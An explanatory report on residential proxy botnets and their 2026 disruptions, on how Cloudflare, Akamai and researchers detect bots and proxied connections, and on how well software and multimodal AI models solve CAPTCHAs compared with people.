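Attackers can also get in without an exploit by logging in with a stolen password. Over one week in January 2026, Google's analysts saw attackers use IPIDEA's exit nodes to guess passwords and to enter victims' cloud software and internal systems. Residential proxies may therefore matter more for logins, where a foreign datacenter address would look suspicious, than for exploits against a server that accepts connections from anywhere.

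The low exploit rate is somewhat encouraging for defenders. If attackers mostly send exploits from datacenters, a company that blocks hosting networks at its VPN gateway would block most of those exploits. But attackers may use datacenters because so few defenders block them, and they could send the same exploits through residential proxies for very little money. If many more organizations blocked hosting networks, the 0.1 percent rate would probably rise.

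### Five disruptions in 2026

Police and technology companies spent much of 2026 trying to reduce the supply of exit nodes. Their first target was IPIDEA, a Chinese company that sold proxies under many brand names. It advertised 6.1 million addresses updated daily, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts IPIDEA* (2026), while GreyNoise puts the network at 9 to 11 million active proxies a day. More than 550 threat groups had used it in one week. In late January, Google took legal action to seize the domains used to control the devices and market the service.

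IPIDEA was back at nearly half strength within hours of a takedown, Lumen's researchers told CyberScoop (*Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*). But for months afterwards, Lumen measured about a third less traffic and a quarter fewer infected devices. The operators tested new control servers in late March and had moved their devices to them by mid-May. In early July the botnet passed its old size, with close to ten million addresses a day.

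In the meantime, some attackers used datacenters instead. GreyNoise saw residential sessions with fingerprints linked to IPIDEA fall by 46 percent between December and February, while sessions with the same fingerprints from hosting networks rose. Those attackers evidently did not need residential IP addresses for at least part of their work.

SocksEscort was much smaller. The U.S. Department of Justice says the service had offered about 369,000 addresses since 2020 but listed only about 8,000 infected routers in February 2026. Investigators from the United States and seven European countries then took down 34 domains and 23 servers. Seizing servers does not remove the malware from infected routers, and the malware could replace a router's built-in software with a version that blocked further updates, leaving the device permanently infected.

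Dutch authorities seized 200 servers in an operation linked to Asocks, a proxy service, and counted more than 17 million infected devices, according to BGR's *Huge Botnet Linked To Russia Infected Over 10 Million Devices*. Lumen, which had been tracking the same botnet, usually saw 100,000 to 200,000 victims. The Dutch total may cover a longer period or include devices that Asocks resold for other networks. It is roughly a hundred times Lumen's usual count, so a headline total can be a poor measure of a network's daily capacity.

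A raid took down the botnet behind Asocks, and by July nobody had rebuilt it, but Asocks was soon operating normally. Immediately after the raid, Lumen saw Asocks's servers connect to two other proxy services, apparently to replace the proxies it had lost.

#### Following the addresses after NetNut

On July 2, the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, whose botnet researchers call Popa. NetNut had gained customers after the action against IPIDEA. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that the botnet has at least 2 million devices and counts 316 groups of attackers that used suspected NetNut exit nodes in one week of June. NetNut's parent company, Alarum Technologies, said it was cooperating with investigators.

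This time the network did go offline, and by July 5 the number of exit addresses that Layer3 Intel saw each hour had dropped by 99.92 percent. The company then checked whether the addresses had left the market or only NetNut. Of the 32.96 million addresses seen on NetNut in the previous 30 days, about half appeared on other proxy networks over the next 14 days.

Home IP addresses are constantly reassigned, so many of those that vanished would have done so without any police action. To allow for this, Layer3 Intel repeated the analysis with a cutoff of June 4, when there was no shutdown. Among addresses seen on NetNut in the two days before each cutoff, 86.3 percent reappeared elsewhere after June 4 and 78.8 percent after the shutdown. For addresses last seen two to four weeks before the cutoff, the figures were 37.1 and 35.2 percent.

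Layer3 Intel applied the June rates to the July addresses and estimated that the seizure removed 1.06 million addresses from the wider market, or about 3 percent of those NetNut had used in its final month. The comparison uses a single placebo date and covers only two weeks, and an address that reappears may belong to a different device by then. Still, the result agrees with IPinfo's finding that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses were also on sale at other services.

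#### Going after the manufacturer

The last of the five actions, which Google announced on November 2, was aimed further up the supply chain. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* concludes that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, deliberately built a backdoor into more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Videostrong sold access to criminal partners, who used it for advertising fraud and to install proxy software. If an owner deleted the backdoor, it reinstalled itself when the box restarted.

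Google banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices and took down the domains that controlled the boxes. It also took down the partners' domains and expects this to cut off at least 10 million more devices that the partners had infected in other ways. Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient helped with the investigation, called the figure of 1.3 million boxes "highly conservative" in KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

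The proxy software on the boxes included a kit from Honeygain, which belongs to the large Lithuanian proxy company Oxylabs. Oxylabs said it had no record of Videostrong and had suspended a supplier linked to the malware, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Google and Partners Dismantle XCPE Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026). If that is true, even a large proxy company may not know where its exit nodes come from.

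Acting against a manufacturer should have a longer-lasting effect than seizing a storefront, because it stops new infected boxes from reaching homes. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* reports that Google expects operators to switch to other malware and rival proxy kits. After the year's earlier disruptions, an attacker who lost one supplier could usually find another within days, often one offering some of the same devices.

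### Recognizing a relayed connection

Blocklists and police action don't stop attackers from using home IP addresses, so some defenders look for signs that a connection has passed through a proxy, such as a mismatch in timing.

A client and server open a TCP connection before the TLS handshake, and the server can time a round trip in each step. On a direct connection, the same device answers both times, so the two round trips take about equally long. A typical residential proxy answers the TCP messages itself but relays the TLS messages to its customer, so the second round trip covers the whole distance to the customer and takes longer.

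For example, if an exit node is 20 milliseconds from the server and the attacker's machine is another 150 milliseconds away, the server measures 20 milliseconds for TCP and 170 for TLS. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) summarizes work by Ramesh and colleagues in which the gap between the two was typically below 50 milliseconds on direct connections and above 50 through a proxy. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) notes that the gap is often large enough to identify residential proxy traffic.

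The method works even on an address nobody has seen before, but it measures only the delay added by the detour. That delay is small when the customer is close to the exit node, and there is none when malware attacks from the infected device itself. A large gap can also have innocent causes.

When Cloudflare built version 8 of its bot-scoring model, it found that high latency did not reliably distinguish proxied requests from direct ones. AminAzad, Vargas and Martinetti report in *Using machine learning to detect bot attacks that leverage residential proxies* that every proxied request in their laboratory tests had high latency, but so did many direct requests in live traffic. Satellite internet providers, for instance, use their own relays to speed up connections, so most visitors in places that depend on satellites would have looked like proxy users.

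The team then found that busy residential proxy addresses followed a distinctive pattern over time, but most proxy addresses sent only a few requests. An exit node also disappears when its owner closes the app. Watching each address for longer and penalizing it afterwards would have caught more proxies, but it would also have penalized the ordinary users who shared those addresses. Over 24 hours, four out of five requests from active proxy addresses came directly from ordinary users.

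Version 8 combines timing and behavior and judges each request separately, so a household can keep using a website while Cloudflare blocks the stranger using its connection. In one attack on a customer's voucher page, which the previous model had missed, the new one correctly classified 95 percent of the requests. To see what this could mean, take 1,000 requests from proxy addresses, of which 800 are direct and 200 relayed:

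- Blocking the addresses stops all 200 relayed requests and turns away all 800 direct ones.
- A model that catches 95 percent of relayed requests stops 190. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of direct requests, it would turn away 8.

The 1 percent is only an illustration, because Cloudflare did not publish a false-positive rate. The 95 percent comes from a single attack that Cloudflare chose to describe, so it is not an estimate of the model's general performance. Cloudflare also reports that the model flags more than 17 million addresses an hour as taking part in residential proxy attacks, but that count does not measure the model's accuracy.

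Internet providers may also be able to recognize residential proxy traffic. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) collected such traffic and trained classifiers to identify it, which could help a provider find exit nodes among its own subscribers. The paper presents this as a way to limit the harm that the proxies do.

A third approach also uses lists, but builds them from different evidence. Companies such as Layer3 Intel and IPinfo subscribe to proxy services and record the exit addresses, much as Mi and colleagues did, so they can list an address before it is used in an attack. Such a list has to change very quickly, and most requests from the addresses on it will still be legitimate. Google appears to have found a compromise. According to Layer3 Intel, Google Search began showing CAPTCHAs in mid-2026 to visitors from known proxy addresses whose browsers had no cookies or history. A resident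 who has used Google before would usually avoid the CAPTCHA, while an automated visitor with a fresh browser would have to solve it.

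## How does a service decide that a visitor is a bot?

When an attack comes through a home connection, a defender can learn very little from the IP address, so a bot management service has to judge the request itself. It combines many small clues, such as the order of the headers, the fonts in the browser and the rhythm of the typing, into a bot score. Cloudflare and Akamai document how their scores work, but not how much weight they give each clue. Independent tests suggest that commercial detectors miss about half of the bots designed to evade them, and that most websites admit an automated browser even if it isn't disguised.

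### How Cloudflare arrives at a score

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* labels a score of 1 "automated", 2 to 29 "likely automated" and 30 to 99 "likely human". On the most expensive plan, four detection engines contribute to the score.

The heuristics engine compares every request with a database of fingerprints that Cloudflare has linked to malicious software. A match normally gives the request a score of 1. Occasionally the engine assigns a 29 instead, because Cloudflare has identified a pattern as automated but is still checking how much other traffic shares it. A 29 is the highest score that still counts as a bot, so a cautious customer can choose to let those requests through.

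A machine-learning model produces most of the scores from 2 to 99 and most of Cloudflare's detections. It uses the request's headers, session characteristics and browser signals to estimate the probability that a person sent the request, then converts that probability to a score. Cloudflare used to release fixed versions of the model months or years apart, such as version 8, which checks for residential proxies. The current system, Adaptive Intelligence, retrains more often, so it can respond sooner to new attacks, but the scores for a site's ordinary traffic may also shift even if the owner changes nothing.

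JavaScript detections run in the visitor's browser. Cloudflare adds to the page a small, invisible script that looks for signs of automation, especially a headless browser, which a program runs without a visible window. This engine can block or challenge the visitor, or pass the request to the other engines.

Cloudflare's optional anomaly detection engine learns what traffic normally looks like on a given site and gives outliers a score of 1, the worst possible. Cloudflare advises against using it on sites that expect a lot of API traffic, meaning requests from programs other than browsers.

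Because a single request can be misleading, Cloudflare also sets a cookie that links a visitor's requests. The model considers the whole pattern, so one odd request has less effect on a real customer's score.

Cloudflare puts search engine crawlers and similar services in a separate group of verified bots, so a site can allow them while blocking other automated traffic. These crawlers usually name themselves in their request headers, but any program can copy a name. Akamai therefore recommends checking at least two factors, for example the name and the network the request came from. Some bot operators have also begun to sign their requests cryptographically.

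A score of 0, which is outside the scale, means that Cloudflare did not evaluate the request, perhaps because a redirect rule handled it first. A rule that blocks everything below 30 without excluding 0 would block these requests too, as happened in the outage of November 2025.

### What the site owner still has to decide

How much Cloudflare does by itself depends on the plan. Cloudflare describes the differences as follows:

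| Plan | Bots it detects | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Simple bots from cloud hosting companies, headless browsers | Cloudflare makes the client do a costly calculation |
| Pro | Simple bots, headless browsers | The owner chooses to allow, block or challenge them |
| Business | The same, plus many sophisticated bots | The owner chooses to allow, block or challenge them |
| Bot Management for Enterprise | Simple and sophisticated bots, headless browsers, anomalies specific to the site | The owner writes rules that use the score |

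The description of the free plan fits the test by Fayolle and colleagues, in which cURL requests from a university address got past the free screening.

The most expensive product, Bot Management, takes the most work to set up. The Business plan has a setting that can block traffic that is definitely automated, but Enterprise customers have to write their own rule for this. Without any rules, Bot Management gives each request a detailed score but blocks very little beyond what a ready-made switch against AI crawlers covers.

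An Enterprise site owner has to choose a threshold, the pages it applies to and the response. A bank might block scores of 1 everywhere, challenge scores from 2 to 29 on its login page, and let all other requests through. The owner also decides whether to keep the JavaScript detections and the cookie, and whether the model updates automatically. Cloudflare says that a fixed version of the model keeps scoring the site's traffic if automatic updates are off. If they are on, the owner should check periodically that the rules still work as intended.

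### Akamai's scale runs the other way

Akamai's Bot Manager gives people low scores and bots high ones, so a score of 95 means nearly the opposite of what it means at Cloudflare.

| | Cloudflare | Akamai |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly software | 1 | 100 |
| Almost certainly a person | 99 | 0 |
| Meaning of 0 | Cloudflare did not evaluate the request | The request triggered no detection |

A score of zero from Akamai means only that it found no evidence of a bot. The corresponding property is called "isHuman", but Akamai's *BotScore Object* defines it as covering requests that have not triggered any detections, so a bot that imitates a person well enough would also fit.

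Akamai sorts its methods for finding undeclared bots into three types. Transparent detection examines the request for anomalies and traces of common bot-building tools. Active detection requires an interaction that confirms the visitor is using a normal web browser. Behavioral detection, which only the Premier version includes, studies how a visitor moves and types on pages such as login and checkout.

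To set up the Premier version, the owner first lists the pages that need protection and the kinds of client that should be using them, such as the company's own mobile app. Akamai's *Handle adversarial bots* then divides the scores into three ranges:

- **Cautious response**, for the requests least likely to come from bots, which the owner should just monitor.
- **Strict response**, for a mixture of bots and people, which the owner may want to challenge.
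- **Aggressive response**, for the highest scores, which the owner may want to deny.

The site owner sets the score boundaries and can use different ones for each page. In Akamai's example, a lenient owner denies only requests that score from 90 to 100. Bot Manager also handles some requests separately so that real people don't get stuck in repeated challenges.

Akamai recommends a few weeks of monitoring before any blocking starts, so that the site owner can learn which bots visit and how well the service recognizes them. During those weeks, the service records attackers without stopping them. Even after blocking starts, Sénécal points out, customers may blame the detector for missing a bot that it recognized but their own response settings let through.

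According to Akamai's *Bot Manager*, scoring starts with the first request, and the score can rise as the same bot sends more requests. This works well against a program that tries thousands of passwords, but the service has much less evidence about an intruder who needs only one request to exploit a flaw.

### What a JA4 fingerprint contains

Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, take apart the TLS fingerprint of Chrome on Linux, which is t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862:

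| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The connection uses TLS over TCP (q would mean QUIC, a newer protocol) |
| 13 | The client supports TLS version 1.3 |
| d | The client named a domain, rather than connecting to a bare IP address |
| 15 | It offers 15 encryption methods |
| 16 | It lists 16 extensions, which are optional features |
| h2 | It wants to continue in HTTP/2 |
| 8daaf6152771 | A hash of the encryption methods |
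| 02713d6af862 | A hash of the extensions and signature methods |

A hash is a short code computed from longer data. Two clients with the same list get the same hash, so a defender can compare clients without storing their whole lists.

JA4 replaced JA3, a method from 2017 that hashed the extensions in the order the client sent them. In early 2023, Google made Chrome shuffle that order on each connection. Sixteen extensions can appear in about 21 trillion orders, so the same browser kept producing new JA3 fingerprints. JA4 sorts the lists before hashing them, so the order doesn't affect the fingerprint.

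Keeping the parts of a JA4 fingerprint separate also helps a defender follow a client that changes only some of its settings. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes an attacker who constantly changed encryption methods while scanning the internet. Each change produced a different JA3 fingerprint but altered only the middle part of the JA4 fingerprint, so GreyNoise could track the attacker by the other two parts.

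A JA4 fingerprint usually identifies the software library that handles the encryption rather than the program using it. Most Go programs share one library, and most Python programs share another. APNIC lists the same JA4 for Sliver, a tool that attackers use to control hacked machines, and for Addigy, a legitimate service for managing Apple devices, because both are written in Go. A company that blocked this fingerprint to keep out Sliver would also block Addigy.

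Blocking an unfamiliar fingerprint is risky too. Some Cloudflare customers who did this with JA3 found that they had blocked a new browser release. Cloudflare now gives its Bot Management customers statistics on how each JA4 fingerprint has behaved across its network over the past hour. Cloudflare's *Signals Intelligence* lists measures such as the share of requests that come from browsers and the number of different IP addresses. In one example, 94.2 percent of the requests with a Chrome fingerprint named a browser in their headers. A visitor who claims to be using Chrome looks suspicious if their fingerprint appears almost entirely in traffic from scripts.

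Bocharov and Martinetti acknowledge that attackers can easily spoof fingerprints. A bot that operates a real copy of Chrome doesn't need to spoof one, since the browser makes the connection and the fingerprint is genuine.

### What the browser adds, and why contradictions matter

The script that collects a browser fingerprint can read the screen size, fonts, time zone, languages, memory and number of processor cores. It can also look for traces that automation tools leave in a browser.

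*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) recorded what scripts looked for on 7,944 popular websites. On 34 percent of them, a script read a setting that browsers switch on when a program controls them. On 46 percent, scripts looked for at least one trace that is useful only for detecting automation. Cloudflare's scripts checked an average of 13 such traces and used all eight kinds of fingerprinting that the researchers tracked. Many sites still looked for PhantomJS, a tool that its developers abandoned years ago.

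Most other attributes are weak evidence on their own. Millions of people use Chrome, so a header that names Chrome hardly distinguishes a person from a bot. A Python TLS fingerprint shows that the client is a program, but the program might belong to a business partner. If the same request has both, at least one of them is misleading, because an ordinary copy of Chrome does not use Python's encryption library. Such a contradiction is stronger evidence than either value alone, since few legitimate visitors have a reason to produce one.

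*FP-Inconsistent* found many contradictions in the data from bots that visited its honeysite. Real iPhones had 12 possible screen resolutions at the time, but the visitors that identified themselves as iPhones reported 83. One seller of bot traffic promised European visitors, and 99.83 percent of its requests came from IP addresses in matching time zones, but only 56 percent of the browsers had their clocks set to such a time zone. Requests with the same cookie should have come from one device, but over time they reported many different types of processor.

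Honest visitors sometimes produce contradictions too. Some people use extensions that disguise their browser, and privacy-focused browsers alter what a script can read. DataDome, which sells bot detection, acknowledges in *The End of Fingerprinting As We Know It* that browser makers' privacy protections are changing the attributes that companies like it have relied on.

### Mouse, keyboard and scrolling

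A bot that operates a genuine browser on a home connection may have a consistent fingerprint at every layer, but the service can still study its behavior. A script on the page records how long each key is held down, the time between keystrokes, the path of the mouse and how the visitor scrolls.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared how people and web agents booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts on a honeysite. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, and some clicked a button without moving the mouse towards it. These differences distinguished agents from people much better than browser fingerprints did. Cloudflare's detection caught only one of the seven agents.

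Servers can also observe some behavior without a script. Akamai notes that bots may skip a page's images and style sheets, which a normal browser loads automatically, and go directly to a function such as search.

Behavioral evidence takes time to collect and is available only if the visitor interacts with a page. A login form provides some because the visitor has to type a name and password, but an exploit sent straight to a server provides none. Programs can also imitate people's mouse movements and typing, so this evidence will likely weaken as bots improve.

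### Why owners choose lenient thresholds

Even a detector that makes few mistakes can block more legitimate requests than hostile ones. If a website gets a million requests and 1 percent are hostile, a detector that catches 95 percent of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 9,500 hostile requests and 9,900 legitimate ones.

- Hostile requests stopped: 95% of 10,000 = 9,500
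- Legitimate requests stopped: 1% of 990,000 = 9,900

The site receives 99 legitimate requests for every hostile one, so a small error rate on the legitimate ones adds up. If *p* is the share of requests that are hostile, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then the share of blocked requests that really are hostile is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

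In the example, this comes to 49 percent. Now suppose that the owner chooses a more lenient threshold, at which the detector catches only 70 percent of hostile requests but wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of the others:

| Threshold | Hostile requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Share of blocked requests that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Lenient | 7,000 | 990 | 88% |

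The strict threshold stops 2,500 more hostile requests than the lenient one, but it also stops 8,910 more legitimate requests. A shop whose hostile requests come mostly from scrapers should choose the lenient threshold.

CrowdSec's *Default Configuration* describes three ready-made settings for this trade-off in a security product that gives more suspicious requests higher scores. The default setting rejects requests that score 75 or more. A strict setting lowers the threshold to 45, for owners who would rather turn away a few real visitors than let a bot through, and a permissive one raises it to 100.

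The best threshold also depends on how much of the traffic is hostile. If a login page receives a million requests during a password-guessing campaign and half come from attackers, the strict detector stops 475,000 hostile requests and only 5,000 legitimate ones. If an intruder sends only 20 of the million requests, it stops 19 of them and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Few owners would accept that on an ordinary page unless the service challenged those visitors instead of blocking them.

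Advertised accuracy is a poor measure of how well a service distinguishes bots from legitimate visitors. According to *FP-Inconsistent*, DataDome advertised an overall accuracy of 99 percent, and a competing service, BotD, advertised 99.5 percent. If only 1 percent of requests are hostile, a detector that never blocks anything is also 99 percent accurate. DataDome's advertised false-positive rate of 0.01 percent is more informative. If that rate is correct, and 990,000 of a million requests are legitimate, the service would wrongly flag only 99 of them.

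### How two commercial detectors did against purchased bots

*FP-Inconsistent* tested DataDome and BotD on bots that neither company had chosen. The researchers bought traffic from 20 sellers who promised realistic visitors, the kind of traffic some website owners buy to inflate their advertising income. They gave each seller a different secret web address on the honeysite and ignored requests to any other address, so they knew that every recorded request came from a bot and which seller had sent it.

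Between September and November 2023, the sellers sent 507,080 requests. DataDome missed 44.56 percent of them and BotD missed 52.93 percent. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) DataDome missed fewer than 3 percent of one seller's requests but 97 percent of another's.

The two detectors also missed different bots. One seller's bots evaded DataDome 75 percent of the time but BotD only 10 percent. The results for the individual sellers imply that at most about 28 percent of all requests evaded both services, so a site that used both would have caught far more than with either one alone.

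IP reputation made little difference to detection. Of the requests from addresses on blocklists, 48.1 percent evaded DataDome and 68.85 percent evaded BotD, both higher than the average for all requests. The researchers suspect that the services avoid relying on lists of whole networks because real users may share a network with bots. A site with a commercial bot detector may therefore not refuse a request from an attacker's rented server just because it comes from a datacenter address.

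The researchers then turned the contradictions they had found into rules. They grouped related attributes, such as everything that describes the screen, and counted how many values of one attribute occurred with each value of another. They used implausibly high counts, like the 83 iPhone resolutions, to find combinations that no real device could have. Other rules flagged a device whose number of processor cores changed between visits.

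These rules caught 48.11 percent of the requests DataDome had missed and 44.95 percent of those BotD had missed. That would lower the share of undetected bots to about 23 percent for DataDome and 29 percent for BotD. Rules based on 80 percent of the requests worked almost as well on the remaining 20 percent, but both sets came from the same sellers, so the rules might do worse against bots from elsewhere.

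The rules also wrongly flagged 3.16 percent of 2,206 requests from students at the researchers' university, or about 70. At that rate, they would flag some 31,000 legitimate requests in the example of a million. The students may be unusual, since the researchers think many of the errors came from people experimenting with browser disguises. Still, the rules seem better suited to triggering a challenge than to blocking visitors outright.

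The sellers advertised their traffic as realistic, so these bots were probably harder to detect than average. They also only had to load a page. Behavioral detection might have caught them if they had needed to log in or fill in a form. DataDome and BotD may also have improved since 2023.

In its 2025 report on bot security, DataDome says that widely used vendors' tools detected between 6 and 42 percent of the bots in its own test. DataDome picked the bots and sells a competing product, so the figures are weak evidence of how those vendors compare with DataDome.

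### What 10,000 websites did with an undisguised bot

A newer independent test measured how websites respond to bots. In February and March 2026, Gundelach and colleagues visited the front pages of the 10,000 most popular sites from rented servers in a German datacenter. They used Chromium (the open-source browser on which Chrome is based) and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. They controlled all four browser setups with the automation framework Playwright and did not try to hide it.

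Headless Chromium was blocked or challenged on 15.2 percent of the sites, and the other three configurations on about 7 percent. More than a fifth of the sites failed for technical reasons such as missing DNS records. Among sites that returned either a normal page or a refusal, about 22 percent refused headless Chromium and 10 percent refused the others. The researchers attribute 82 percent of the refusals to bot detection. The remaining refusals came from sites that treated all four configurations alike, perhaps because they blocked the datacenter's network or visitors from Germany.

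Most of the additional refusals for headless Chromium depended on the word "HeadlessChrome" in its headers. The researchers revisited the sites that had refused only this configuration, this time giving it the headers of a normal Chromium browser. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (75 percent) let it in. The other 194 must have used other evidence.

All four configurations had a datacenter address and a browser setting that revealed the automation, yet about nine in ten responding sites served the three less conspicuous ones. Nearly half of the sites had scripts that checked for such signs of automation. Evidently, many site owners collect this evidence but don't act on it, or act on it only on other pages.

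Refusals depended more on which company's network was in front of a site than on the site's popularity. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, 37 percent refused at least one configuration, as did 26 percent of those behind Akamai, 16 percent of those on Amazon's network and 5 percent of those on Google's. Gundelach and colleagues point out that Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for its free customers, while Amazon's customers have to opt in and pay for it.

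Blocking may have become more common. A study published in 2020, which Gundelach and colleagues cite, found that 291 of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked headless Chromium. The two studies used different methods, so the increase to 1,521 sites is only a rough indication.

The 2026 test had no human visitors for comparison, and it could not detect sites that served bots altered content instead of an error. It also covered only front pages, which owners have good reason to leave open. A shop that allows an automated browser on its front page might still refuse it at the login page, where a bot with a stolen password can do far more harm.

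## Do CAPTCHAs still stop software?

A CAPTCHA helps only if people pass it and software fails it. Researchers have built software that does at least as well as people on nearly all the types that popular websites use. AI models still fail some newer puzzles, but many people fail those too. An attacker can also buy a solved CAPTCHA for a fraction of a cent.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

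In November 1999, the news site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own universities. Each of the two received more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, the 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues that gave CAPTCHAs a theoretical basis, includes the poll among its examples. Yahoo was already using one of their designs, which asked people to read a distorted word before opening an email account.

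The idea came from cryptography. Cryptographers trust an encryption method if breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve. A CAPTCHA relies on an unsolved problem in AI instead. Formally, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a share α of people have a probability greater than β of passing.
- Any program with a probability greater than η of passing would also provide a solution to a hard AI problem.

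"Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and AI researchers agree it would be difficult to write one. The test's code must be public, and only the random choice of puzzle may stay secret, so a designer can't rely on a hidden collection of pictures.

Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs a win-win situation because either the test keeps programs out or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They acknowledged that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. But a CAPTCHA has to work only at the moment a visitor answers it, so designers could switch to a new problem whenever an old one was solved.

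They also showed that a test can work in principle even if people do only slightly better than programs, because repeating the test widens the gap. A program that passes 10 percent of the time will pass twice in a row only 1 percent of the time.

### Why each generation fell

Machine learning became very good at the narrow task of reading distorted text. Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, announced that Google's software could solve the hardest variant of these CAPTCHAs with 99.8 percent accuracy. Google was then introducing the second version of its reCAPTCHA service, which begins with a checkbox labeled "I'm not a robot". The service analyzes the visitor's behavior in the background and, if the result is unclear, asks the visitor to select, say, all the cats in a grid of photos.

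*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) reports that researchers had automated both the checkbox and the image grid with high accuracy by 2016. reCAPTCHA was designed to reuse people's answers as training data for machine learning, so its users were helping to solve the problem the test depended on.

Slider CAPTCHAs ask the visitor to drag a puzzle piece into a gap. Image-processing software can easily find the gap, so these CAPTCHAs also check the timing and precision of the drag, but software can imitate those too.

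These failures all occur because a CAPTCHA must generate and grade its own puzzles, and anyone who can generate similar ones has an endless supply of training examples with correct answers. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) created 50,000 puzzles of 20 types and used some of them to train a small open model, raising its success rate from 11.4 to 71.7 percent. Much of the gain came from learning to finish the task. The untrained model submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts, even though four of the 20 types submit automatically.

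### People against machines

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds they had found on popular websites. They then compared the results with the best published attacks:

| Type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Software: seconds | Software: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
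| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha image grid | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The table somewhat understates human performance. The checkbox figure is the share of participants whom Google let through without an image grid, so the others did not necessarily make a mistake. For distorted text, the researchers measured how often participants agreed with one another, and ignoring capitalization raised agreement to between 73 and 93 percent. The software figures come from separate papers, some several years old, and the services may have changed since. Even so, software did not do clearly worse than people on any CAPTCHA type with results for both.

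People did better in the university study by Searles, Prapty and Tsudik. Over 13 months, more than 3,600 people, nearly all students, encountered reCAPTCHA when they created an account or recovered a password, without knowing they were in a study. They got 93 percent of the image grids right. A session took 1.85 seconds on average with the checkbox alone and 10.3 seconds with images. The researchers had to estimate this split because Google did not tell them which sessions included images. The participants were also young and used to computers, and reCAPTCHA was on its easiest setting.

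Searles, Prapty and Tsudik concluded that websites should abandon this version of reCAPTCHA because it has an immense cost and provides no security. They estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on at least 512 billion sessions, or 5.8 seconds per session. The average in their own study was 3.5 seconds, which would give about 500 million hours. Their session count is also a rough extrapolation from a 2010 report of 100 million daily users.

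CAPTCHAs also hurt site owners, because some visitors give up. In a follow-up experiment by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 174 of 574 paid participants (30 percent) quit before finishing a series of ten CAPTCHAs. Those who were given the CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up just to solve them. An online shopper would normally see only one CAPTCHA, so 30 percent is too high an estimate for an ordinary purchase.

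### What AI models can and cannot solve

Older attack software usually had to be trained for a specific type of CAPTCHA. A multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images) can read the instructions and attempt a type it was not trained on.

In May 2025, such models were still far behind people. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 225 puzzles of 20 types, leaving out distorted text and simple image classification because basic software could already solve them. People solved 93.3 percent, while the best web agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40 percent. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25 percent, and one running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 20 percent. Each agent appears to have faced one puzzle of each type, so o3's score probably means 8 puzzles out of 20.

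Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, used 378 puzzles of 18 types from the same collection to study why models fail. They tested GPT-5, two settings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL. GPT-5 scored highest, at 60.7 percent. The models easily recognized animals or matched objects, but on six types they averaged below 20 percent, even with carefully written instructions.

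The models often understood these puzzles and still gave the wrong answer, as GPT-5's written reasoning shows:

- **Precise location.** In a puzzle that required placing a dot at the end of a car's route, GPT-5 described how to trace the route correctly and then chose a point more than 700 pixels from the target.
- **Ordered clicks.** It named the icons in the right order but gave positions that were 40 to 300 pixels off.
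- **Counting in clutter.** Asked to add up the top faces of several groups of dice, it answered 92 instead of 69. Its method was sound, but it had probably counted some side faces or misread some numbers.

Wang and colleagues used these weaknesses to redesign an animal-selection puzzle so that it also required counting and a precise click. The best models' success rate fell from over 95 percent to zero.

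Some of these weaknesses did not last long. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on 4,000 fresh puzzles, including all six of the hard types. The models had to operate the page themselves with clicks and drags. This table compares people with the best of three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) and with the small model trained on such puzzles:

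| Puzzle | People | Best commercial model | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a dot at a given point | 100% | 88.5% | 20.1% |
| Click icons in order | 97.5% | 81.5% | 90.1% |
| Rotate an object to match | 100% | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| Pick the largest area | 97.5% | 37.5% | 60.6% |
| Add up dice | 83.0% | 22.5% | 7.3% |
| Select all patches showing an object | 73.5% | 12.5% | 10.4% |

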